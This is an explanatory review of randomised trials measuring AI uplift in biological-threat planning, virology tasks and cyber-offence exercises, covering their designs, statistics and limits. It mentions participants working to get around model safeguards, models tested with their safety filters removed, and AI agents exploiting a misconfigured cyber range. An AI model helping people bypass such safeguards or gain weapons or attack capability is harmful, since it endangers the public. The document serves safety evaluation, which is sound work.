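# Randomised trials of AI uplift against ordinary tools in cyber offence, biology and medicine

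## What an uplift trial measures and why it needs a control group

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them to use either the model or only ordinary tools, and compare what the two groups achieve. Governments and AI companies worry most about tasks where success could help someone do great harm, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. Researchers also use the method to study harmless work. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists trials on programming, legal services and customer service.

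Developers have built the idea into their safety commitments. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same novice would have managed without the model, for example with a search engine.

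A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for a model, cannot make that comparison because no person takes part. A model may answer a hard virology question correctly, but this doesn't show whether an untrained person would have known to ask it, could have acted on the answer, or would have found the answer on the web anyway. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, add that benchmarks miss the hands-on skill laboratory work demands.

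Asking experts to judge a model's answers, as Google once did with 50 adversarial questions, tests the answers but not anyone's ability to use them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, has a similar limit. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it usually stops once the harmful text appears, and that its reports rarely include a comparison with web search.

### Two outcomes for one person

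Uplift is the change in what people achieve that is caused by giving them access to an AI model. For a single person, it is the difference between two outcomes: the one that would follow if the person had the model, and the one that would follow if the same person, at the same time, did not. The statistician Paul Holland set out this way of thinking, which he credits to Donald Rubin, in a paper that remains a standard reference. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the effect of a treatment *t* on a person *u* as

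$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where *Y* is the outcome and *c* is the control condition. Here *t* is access to the model and *c* is work with ordinary tools. The formula has no version without *c*. An effect is always relative to some alternative, so "the uplift from this model" is an unfinished phrase until someone names the alternative.

Once a person has tried the task with the model, nobody can observe how they would have done on that attempt without it. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

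If a trial tests the same person first without a model and then with one, learning or tiredness can also change the second result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures of uplift, one of which has this problem. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One group of non-experts wrote a plan without a model on the first day and revised it with one on the second. The researchers call the improvement "revisionist" uplift. No group revised its plans without a model on the second day, so the figure mixes the model's contribution with the effect of a second day of work. The other measure, "generative" uplift, avoids this by comparing plans that one group wrote with the model from the start against first-day plans that other people wrote without it.

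That second measure relies on what Holland calls the statistical solution. It gives up on the individual and estimates an average:

$$T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

The two averages can come from different people, provided that the two groups are alike in everything else that affects success. Random assignment justifies treating them as alike. If participants could choose, keen or technically able people might pick the model more often, and their success would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment does not depend on keenness, ability or any other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, more so when they are small, and statistical tests allow for this.

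For a task that people either complete or fail, the average effect is the share who would succeed only with the model minus the share who would succeed only without it. A few people may fall into the second group because the model would lead them to a wrong answer. People who would succeed in both conditions, or in neither, count towards neither share. A trial measures only the difference between the two shares, so an average near zero can mean that the model made no difference to anyone, or that it helped some people and set back as many others.

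### The parts of a trial

The design of an uplift trial starts from what security researchers call a threat model, a description of a person of concern and their aims and resources. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, that person was a novice trying to acquire laboratory skills without outside help. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model a workflow in viral reverse genetics, a set of techniques in virus research.

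Eligibility rules translate the threat model into criteria for recruiting participants. Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for most of their domains. Participants in the biology part needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science, but could not have a degree in the field or equivalent experience. Changing either limit changes the question under study, since people with no science background, for example, represent a different kind of attacker.

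Hong and colleagues assigned 77 people to an assisted arm and 76 to a control arm. The control arm could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube and read-only discussion forums, on study laptops that blocked AI models. The assisted arm had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before assignment. If only the assisted arm had received it, the result would have combined the effect of the models with the effect of the training. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial therefore estimates what the models could contribute to someone whom the filters did not stop, which may be more than the public products would contribute.

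The task is nearly always a substitute for the real activity, which researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out. The outcome is the measurement used to compare the arms, and careful teams choose it in advance. Before their trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of three core tasks out of the five as their outcome. Written plans have no clear point of completion, so Gupta and colleagues had experts rate their accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

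Assessors should not know which arm produced the work they are scoring, since an assessor who expects the model to help may mark the work of those who used it generously. Both of these studies scored blind. Participants, however, will almost certainly know whether they have a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, warns that control participants may become discouraged, which inflates the measured effect of the model, or work harder to prove that they can do without it, which reduces the measured effect.

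### Being offered a model and using it

Random assignment determines who may use the model, but participants given access may not use it, and those in the control group may use it anyway. Comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of what participants did, measures the effect of being offered the model, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect.

In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues kept all 153 participants in their assigned arms and counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison, because people who drop out are seldom a random selection. If the control participants who struggle most give up, those who remain are abler, and the model looks less useful than it was. The team also reported results for the 128 who attended regularly, but these deserve more caution because attendance,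 unlike assignment, was not randomised.

Researchers can sometimes calculate the effect of using a model from the separate effect of being offered it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment on a work task, estimated that 13% of its control group had used AI anyway, a problem known as contamination. Use differed between the arms by about 70 percentage points, rather than the 100 that full compliance would give. Suppose a trial with such a gap found a success rate 10 points higher in the assisted arm. Dividing 10 by 0.70 gives about 14 points, the average effect on people who use the model if and only if they are assigned to it. The division is valid only if the offer affects success solely through use, and if nobody would use the model only when assigned to the control group.

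Whether the effect of offering the model or the effect of using it matters more depends on the decision. The effect of the offer suits a decision about general release, where many people will have access and some will ignore it. A determined attacker would presumably use the model, so the effect of the offer understates the concern about that person if some participants barely used it. Even the effect of use reflects only how the participants used the model, and they may have used it poorly.

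### Differences and ratios

Researchers commonly express the gap between the arms as a risk difference or a risk ratio. The risk difference is the success rate in the assisted arm minus the rate in the control arm, and the risk ratio is the assisted arm's rate divided by the control arm's. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.

| | Control arm | Assisted arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
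|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | 5 succeed | 15 succeed | 10 points | 3 |
| Easier task | 50 succeed | 60 succeed | 10 points | 1.2 |

The difference in success rates is the number of additional people who succeed, which is ten for every hundred who get access in both trials. The ratio, which measures how many times as likely success becomes with the model, is three on the harder task and only slightly above one on the easier task. Estimating how many more capable attackers a release would create requires the difference, while the ratio is useful for judging whether the model makes a rare achievement less rare.

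The choice between the ratio and the difference matters even more when a reader applies the result to other people. In a population where one person in 10,000 would succeed with ordinary tools, AI access would add two successes per 10,000 people if the ratio of 3 held, but a thousand if the difference of 10 points held. The trial alone does not show that either figure would hold in that population.

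Vaccaro and colleagues argue for the ratio as the main measure because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks. When nobody in the control condition can succeed, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a flag for a wholly new capability. This is sensible in principle but hazardous in a small trial, because zero successes among 20 control participants is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and a single success in the assisted arm would then raise the flag. Comparability across tasks also has limits. Counting failures instead of successes in the table gives ratios of 0.89 and 0.8, so the easier task now shows the larger proportional change. And a ratio of expert ratings means little unless a score of zero stands for no performance at all.

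It is safest to report the raw counts. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people in the assisted arm completed the core workflow, against 5 of 76 in the control arm. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people succeeded that the data are compatible with both a large drop in the completion rate and a more than twofold rise.

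### Other senses of "uplift"

Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some such studies find no gain from AI.

Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) connected it with harmful tasks and bad actors. The same paper reports that Anthropic used the term for CBRN risks without defining a method, and that OpenAI used it for a change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), "volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks that can be launched, estimated by experts rather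 than measured in a trial.

Safety frameworks qualify the word "uplift" with an adjective. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without specifying what counts as material. Gupta and colleagues require the effect to be statistically significant and of meaningful size. This helps, but someone still has to decide what size is meaningful.

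### What a result can be made to support

Methodologists group the ways a trial can mislead under four kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well what the trial sets up and measures matches what people want to know. For example, a high mark for a written plan may not reflect an ability to carry it out. Internal validity holds if access to the model, rather than some other difference between the arms, caused the gap in results. External validity is how far the finding applies to other people, tasks, settings and models. Statistical validity depends on whether the trial has enough data and a sound enough analysis to support the size and certainty of the claimed effect.

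Random assignment protects the second of these but does little to protect the rest. The trial's result is evidence about an attacker outside the trial only under two further assumptions.

One assumption in an uplift trial is that the participants' skill represents that of the people of concern. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners, note that researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or experts, whose motives differ. The match depends on experience with AI as well as knowledge of the field. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift in a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

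The other assumption is that the control arm has the tools those people would have without the model. Some studies allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. AI has also spread into everyday tools, and openly available models have improved. Comparison with a control arm that has no AI measures what a model adds to the internet without AI, but a developer deciding whether to release another model needs to know what it adds to the AI an attacker can already get.

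## Trials with written biology tasks

In many uplift trials in biology, participants write a plan or answer a set of questions, and their work is scored by experts or against an answer key. These trials avoid the dangers of laboratory work, and researchers can repeat them when a new model appears. Their published results range from no detectable difference between the arms to a severalfold gain. The models improved a great deal between the first trials and the latest, but the trials also differ in their participants, their scoring and how their headline figures were calculated.

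### Two early studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial in which teams of three at RAND played malicious groups and wrote a plan for a biological attack. The trial used language models from the summer of 2023. The main comparison covered twelve teams, three on each of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the web, one also had a model labelled LLM A, and one also had a model labelled LLM B. The researchers assigned scenarios and tools at random. Each team had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member. Most teams were meant to include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone familiar with language models.

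Four biology experts and four security experts rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days, heard the lowest and highest scorers defend their marks, and scored again. The researchers combined the biological score *B* and the operational score *O* into a measure of viability:

$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

This geometric mean penalises uneven plans, because good logistics cannot make up for biology that does not work. One LLM A cell scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

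The web-only cells averaged 3.52, and the cells with a model averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

A null result from only twelve cells warrants little confidence. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Scores in the four web-only cells alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. The absolute scores are better evidence for the conclusion, because no plan in either arm reached the part of the scale that the researchers labelled satisfactory.

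Three more cells, all with a model, brought the total to 15. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest. The third was made up of people skilled at getting past a model's safeguards. Its plan scored highest, at 5.24, but only four experts rated it, and it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, this cell also appears to have earned its biology score by reading published research carefully, with little help from the model. None of the three cells had a web-only counterpart, so their scores show how much the make-up of a team matters but cannot be used to estimate uplift for such teams.

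Safeguards complicate the main comparison too. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the web and worked under much the same conditions as the control arm. LLM B answered more freely, but its users spent time checking its answers. The exercise therefore tested models with safeguards, and participants often could not make full use of them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 people who had biology doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 who had taken at least one university biology course. The company randomly assigned half of each group to use the web alone and half to use the web plus GPT-4. Experts given GPT-4 received a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while students received the standard version. The designers divided the creation of a biological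 threat into five stages, and each participant worked alone on one task per stage in a supervised session of up to five hours. All but two participants finished in time, and the median participant needed about three hours.

A specialist in biological risk scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist confirmed the scores. In the accuracy scoring, anyone who missed an early step earned no points for later steps in that part. Access to GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. It also raised completeness, a measure of how much necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively, but did not reduce the time the tasks took.

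None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction requires stronger evidence for each result because, when researchers run many tests, a few will look significant by luck. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome it tested.

OpenAI also objected to using statistical significance as the test of danger, because conventional methods mainly limit false alarms, while for a warning system a missed danger may be much worse. The objection is fair, but a lower threshold for significance would not show how large the effect is. Only a larger trial could measure that, and OpenAI had kept the number of participants small partly because each one learns something about how to create a threat.

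The difference between the two gains does not show that experts benefit more than beginners, because the two groups used different versions of the model. Students with the standard GPT-4 spent part of their limited time trying to get around its safeguards, and about 10% of their conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% for the experts. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the student group, which was more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended.

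### Anthropic's planning trials

By 2025 Anthropic was using written plans to help decide which protections a new model needed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the assisted group also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, who were contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Anthropic says on its Frontier Red Team page that it chose the internet as the control because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

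Anthropic reports, in a passage reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, that people with access to the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures. The usually quoted ratios of assisted score to control score are 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

These ratios compare scores on a rubric, so a ratio of 2.53 does not mean that a person with Claude Opus 4 is two and a half times as likely to obtain a weapon. With eight to ten people in a group, one or two unusually able participants can also change the average substantially.

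A ratio of average marks also has a maximum, which depends on the control group's score. If the control group averages 40% of full marks, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, however good the model is. A company that decides in advance to act at a certain ratio therefore has to monitor the control score, because more skilled recruits or better search tools would raise that score and could make the threshold impossible to reach.

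Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. The company called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The planning trial was only part of the evidence behind the decision. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's wider conclusion that testers saw substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition pathway, although both Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

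Some other evidence pointed the other way. In the system card for the two models, the developer's report on its tests, Anthropic describes 33 questions on biological weapons that Deloitte staff wrote. Anthropic tested the model alone as a proxy for an "uplifted novice", and set the threshold at matching or beating experts on 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor. Anthropic put little trust in this result because the human grading was unreliable. Human graders also marked the planning trial, so the same doubt could apply there.

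Anthropic reported a trial of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview on a virology task, which is not directly comparable with the acquisition plans. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card's evaluations, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent that could carry out steps by itself. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, and the highest possible ratio was 3.7. People assisted by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those assisted by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If a critical failure means an error that would make the plan fail, the typical assisted plan still contained several, so a large rise in the average score can leave few people, or nobody, with a plan that would work.

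### Fifty-seven novices and eight task sets

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used hundreds of questions, most with known answers, instead of the single plan. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that serves both legitimate research and misuse. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The eight task sets included laboratory troubleshooting, work with human pathogens, interpretation of research literature and coding for biology. Participants had an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

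People in the assisted condition could use several models and compare their answers, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through the study. Once an hour, they could also request a long research report from a Google tool. People in the control condition could use the web but no language models, and used a search setting that hides Google's AI summaries. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

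The study combines two experiments. In the first, researchers randomly assigned each of 47 participants to one condition for the coding and long-form tasks. These participants had a background in science or engineering and some programming experience. In the second, ten other participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the remaining six sets over two months. They alternated between the conditions by a fixed rule, so each served as their own comparison.

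Alternation removes the effect of differences between people that would be a serious problem in a group of ten. But someone who learns a concept from a model on Monday can use it on Tuesday without one, which would make the measured gain too small. With a fixed order, people also know which condition comes next, so they may prepare for a session or make less effort.

These ten people faced 206 questions, usually with two participants per question. The large number of questions makes the result informative about many kinds of problem. It is much less informative about variation between people, because six of the eight task sets depend on how the same ten people search, read and use a chatbot.

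Zhang and colleagues found that assisted participants did better on seven of the eight sets. The table shows three sets for which they report scores in both conditions, and one task from their coding set. The differences and ratios are calculated from those scores.

| Tasks | Control | Assisted | Difference | Ratio | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.226 | 5.4 | 0.222 |
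| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.309 | 4.0 | 0.310 |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | 0.611 | 4.7 | not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 | 0.9 | not given |

In the first two tests, participants must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Low scores are therefore likely, and a person who is nearly right scores the same as one who guesses. For this reason, the researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to be correct. The assisted participants also did better on this measure.

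Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts could use the web but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on tests such as the two in the table. This difference weakens the claim that novices outperform experts. It doesn't explain the gap between novices with and without AI, who had the same time limits.

On the long virology task, the model gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key research paper at the start, so nobody needed a model to find it. If they are right, much of the gain on other tasks may come from finding and sorting information. The evidence for this is weak, because only about 15 people attempted the task and the researchers accidentally left part of the question out of the instructions. One of the coding tasks provided no information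 about uplift because nobody in either condition scored a point.

### Where the figure of 4.16 comes from

The main result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without. The paper also reports adjusted accuracy of approximately 5% without models and over 17% with them. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, well below 4.16.

The discrepancy arises because 4.16 is an odds ratio, as the label on its 95% confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) indicates. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy they are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. If the control rate is exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to an assisted rate of just under 18%:

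$$\frac{0.18/0.82}{0.05/0.95} \approx 4.2 \qquad\text{while}\qquad \frac{0.18}{0.05} = 3.6$$

On these figures, novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate, and gained about 13 correct answers per hundred. Statisticians often work with odds because the usual methods of adjusting for differences between people and questions produce odds ratios. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes common. A rise from 50% to 80%, for example, gives a ratio of accuracies of 1.6 and an odds ratio of 4. The odds ratio of 4.16 therefore can't be used to multiply accuracy, since a group that already answers half the questions correctly would then have an accuracy above 200%.

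The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, given its size, but other factors may have affected it. Participants knew which condition they were in. The researchers recorded model use only on their own platform and could not rule out use elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely because most participants in the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay, with no bonus for correct answers. That pay structure also gave control participants little reason to continue a search that seemed hopeless. A motivated attacker might do better with the web alone than these participants did, which would narrow the gap, but might also get more out of the models.

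### What the figure of 89.6% measures

Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of the assisted participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure comes from free-text notes that participants wrote after each task, not from a survey question. A language model labelled the notes by theme and found complaints about safeguards in the notes of 10.4% of these participants. The 89.6% are the rest, whose notes it did not label as containing such complaints.

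If participants did not mention refusals, that is only weak evidence that refusals caused them no difficulty. Participants were invited to describe when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but were not asked specifically about refusals, and someone who met a refusal and switched to another model may not have thought it worth recording. The labels are also doubtful, because the same analysis applied "LLM refusal" to 22.1% of the control participants, who had no model that could refuse them. Either the label means something else or the labelling was often wrong.

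Many of the test questions concern failed experiments, which safeguards have to let legitimate researchers ask about. But on the long virology task, which comes closer to a full construction project, two of the four models that the researchers tested without human participants refused most or all of the prompts. The 89.6% is reasonable evidence that safeguards seldom stopped people from working on these questions, but weak evidence of how they would affect someone who openly asks for help with a weapon.

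### From a written answer to a real attempt

Written trials can show whether a model helps people find knowledge and organise it into a plan. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information its participants could find with an ordinary search, and concluded that a lack of access to laboratories and expertise is more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. The low control scores in the later study are compatible with this, because novices may struggle to understand documents that anyone can download. One control participant found the available sources "far too complex for me to understand". A model can help such a novice by explaining the documents, without revealing any secret information.

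People can write a better document without understanding the subject better. OpenAI warned that the gain in completeness in its trial might come from the length of GPT-4's answers, since people who search the web do not write down every detail they find. Zhang and colleagues found that assisted responses were about 38 words longer and often appeared to contain text copied from a model. Copied text may be enough for someone following a fixed plan, but a person who has to adapt when a step fails needs to understand it.

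They also need to know which answers to trust. When assisted participants in that study said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45%, compared with about 35% for control participants at the same level of confidence. The models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers but still left them badly overconfident. An attacker has no answer key like the one used in a trial, and may discover a mistake only after spending months and money on it.

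The researchers acknowledge that none of these studies tested execution. Mouton and colleagues expected laboratory work to be harder than planning, and OpenAI wrote that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question, but they also argue that models may be lowering what they see as a historic barrier to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their data support the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people acquire by doing and struggle to put into words, so a written question can test it only indirectly. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which also used models from 2025, found no clear gain in completed workflows.

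Even for planning, nobody has established how a score translates into a chance of success. Suppose a plan has five independent steps that must all be right. If a model raises the chance of getting each step right from 40% to 60%, the average mark rises by half, but the chance of a fully correct plan rises nearly eightfold, from about 1% to about 8%. If novices cannot get one of the steps right with or without the model, the average mark still rises, but the chance of a fully correct plan stays at zero. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, but conceded that in principle only a 10 indicated success.

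## Trials in cyber-offence exercises

Volunteers in computer security trials can attempt the task itself, whereas the written biology trials stop at an answer or a plan. Participants attack practice systems, often in a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), where breaking in reveals a hidden string of text, the flag, that proves success. The most informative evidence comes from a trial of 157 people that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which AI did not clearly raise the share of people who completed a whole attack. Security competitions from the same period suggest large gains for teams with AI, but those teams chose whether to use it.

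### What a practice system can test

Software can instantly check whether a flag is correct, so nobody has to judge the quality of an attack. The written trials needed experts to grade plans, and Anthropic came to distrust some of the grading it had paid for. The organisers of a cyber exercise also own the target, so a successful attack harms no one, and participants can do something much closer to a real attack than writing about one.

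Most attacks have stages that each depend on the one before, and designers can place a question or a flag at every stage. Researchers can then measure how far people get as well as whether they finish, which is useful when few finish. Designers can also write new challenges, so that the solutions are not online or in a model's training data. For example, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour university event with 17 unreleased challenges at three levels of difficulty.

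Automatic scoring records whether a participant captured the flag, but not how. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AI models attacked a practice company network without human help. The designers intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a configuration mistake let them skip this step and reach protected machines. The runs still counted as solved. A human participant could benefit from a similar mistake, so researchers need activity logs as well as scores.

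That network ran automated protection software but had no security staff, incident response or real users. Most exercises are even simpler. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

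The absence of defenders could make measured uplift too high or too low. A novice who tries one chatbot suggestion after another can fail hundreds of times on a practice system without consequence, while on a guarded network the failed attempts might give them away. But an exercise without defenders also doesn't measure how much a model helps people avoid detection.

Participants know that the system has a weakness, because otherwise there would be no flag to find. Real attackers have to find a suitable target, though they can also abandon a well-protected one and try others until they reach one that is badly maintained. They also risk arrest, while a participant who fails has only lost some time. Some people who succeed in a trial would never take that risk, and a model that makes an attack easier does not necessarily make them more willing to attempt one.

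### Earlier studies

AISI was already studying cyberattacks by novices when it published its first findings on language models. According to Verdict, the institute and the security firm Trail of Bits found that models could help novices with some malicious tasks. The models were faster than web search, but in many cases they gave users broadly the same level of information.

In 2024 Meta tested the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that each person first attempted a challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. Neither the experts nor the novices completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model.

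Everybody worked in the same order, so the difference between the two sessions has at least three possible sources. If *a* is the effect of the model, *p* the effect of having practised on the first challenge, and *d* the effect of any difference in difficulty, then

$$\text{observed gain} = a + p + d$$

The design yields a single number that combines the effect of the model (*a*), the effect of practice (*p*) and any difference in difficulty between the challenges. Researchers can separate these by randomising the order of the two conditions and which challenge is attempted under each. Differences in difficulty then cancel out on average. People who start without the model show a gain of *a* + *p*, those who start with it show a gain of *a* − *p*, and the average of the two is *a*. This works only if practice helps equally in both orders and nothing learned from the model carries over.

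Practice alone should have improved participants' performance in the second session of Meta's study, so the lack of a significant gain is slightly stronger evidence that AI did not help. Tiredness or a harder second challenge could still have hidden a real benefit.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study of later models by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did find a gain, though in progress through an attack rather than completion. "Script kiddie" is a dismissive name for an attacker with little skill. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Some had code written by mid-2025 models, while others had only the internet. Those with the code completed an average of 0.88 more steps (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

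When the researchers analysed the results task by task, a randomly chosen participant with the code had a 59% chance of outperforming one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result is consistent with no effect. This analysis had little power because there were only eight tasks, and its result is compatible with the earlier one. But the tasks were meant to be within a novice's reach, and experts had already divided them into steps they had confirmed were feasible. A novice outside the study would have to find those steps first.

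Che and colleagues also report that, among people who worked in both conditions, the weaker performers benefited most and closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. A result like this can arise partly by chance. If researchers identify weaker performers by their low scores without the code, some of those people just had a bad day and would tend to score higher next time with or without help.

### The RAND trial

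AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than expert offensive researchers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools, and the other half were in control groups without AI access.

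The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use. The challenges formed three attack chains of differing difficulty, and participants had eight hours for the harder ones.

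The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so a person had to explain the problem, understand the reply and act on it. The results are therefore a limited guide to later tools. Sperisen and colleagues found that an AI agent from 2026 could solve each of the challenges in under an hour with little guidance.

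The main outcome was completion of an entire chain. Aguirre and colleagues found that differences between the arms were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. Almost nobody in either arm completed the harder chains, so those chains provided little evidence about uplift in end-to-end success.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices benefit more, and they are right to be cautious. If each tier had 40 people in each arm and about half of them completed the chain, for example, the 95% confidence interval for an 18-point gain would run from roughly −4 to 40 points. The interval for the 13-point gap between the tiers would be wider, from about −18 to 44 points, because the gap combines the errors of two estimates.

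The trial neither establishes nor rules out an 18-point gain among novices, and readers could easily mistake "no significant uplift" for "no uplift".

#### Getting started and getting to the end

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the attack. They suggest that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found in their competition's chat logs that some participants with little or no relevant knowledge used the assistant to learn concepts and then solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted.

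What the gain implies about attackers depends on whether it comes from skill or motivation. A criminal who expects to make money may persist where a volunteer would give up after an hour of confusion. If the model mainly keeps discouraged people going, it may add little for a determined attacker but a good deal for someone with a passing interest who would otherwise have stopped. To address this second group, RAND recommends that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that companies prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

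Comparing results at later stages can mislead, because the participants who reach those stages are no longer the randomised groups. Suppose that 50 of 100 control participants answer the first question and 20 of those finish. With a model, 80 of 100 answer the first question. The 50 who would have answered it anyway still produce 20 finishers, while the 30 who needed the model are weaker and produce 6. The model group then has more finishers in total, but a lower finishing rate among those who answered the first question (26 of 80, or 33%, against 20 of 50, or 40%).

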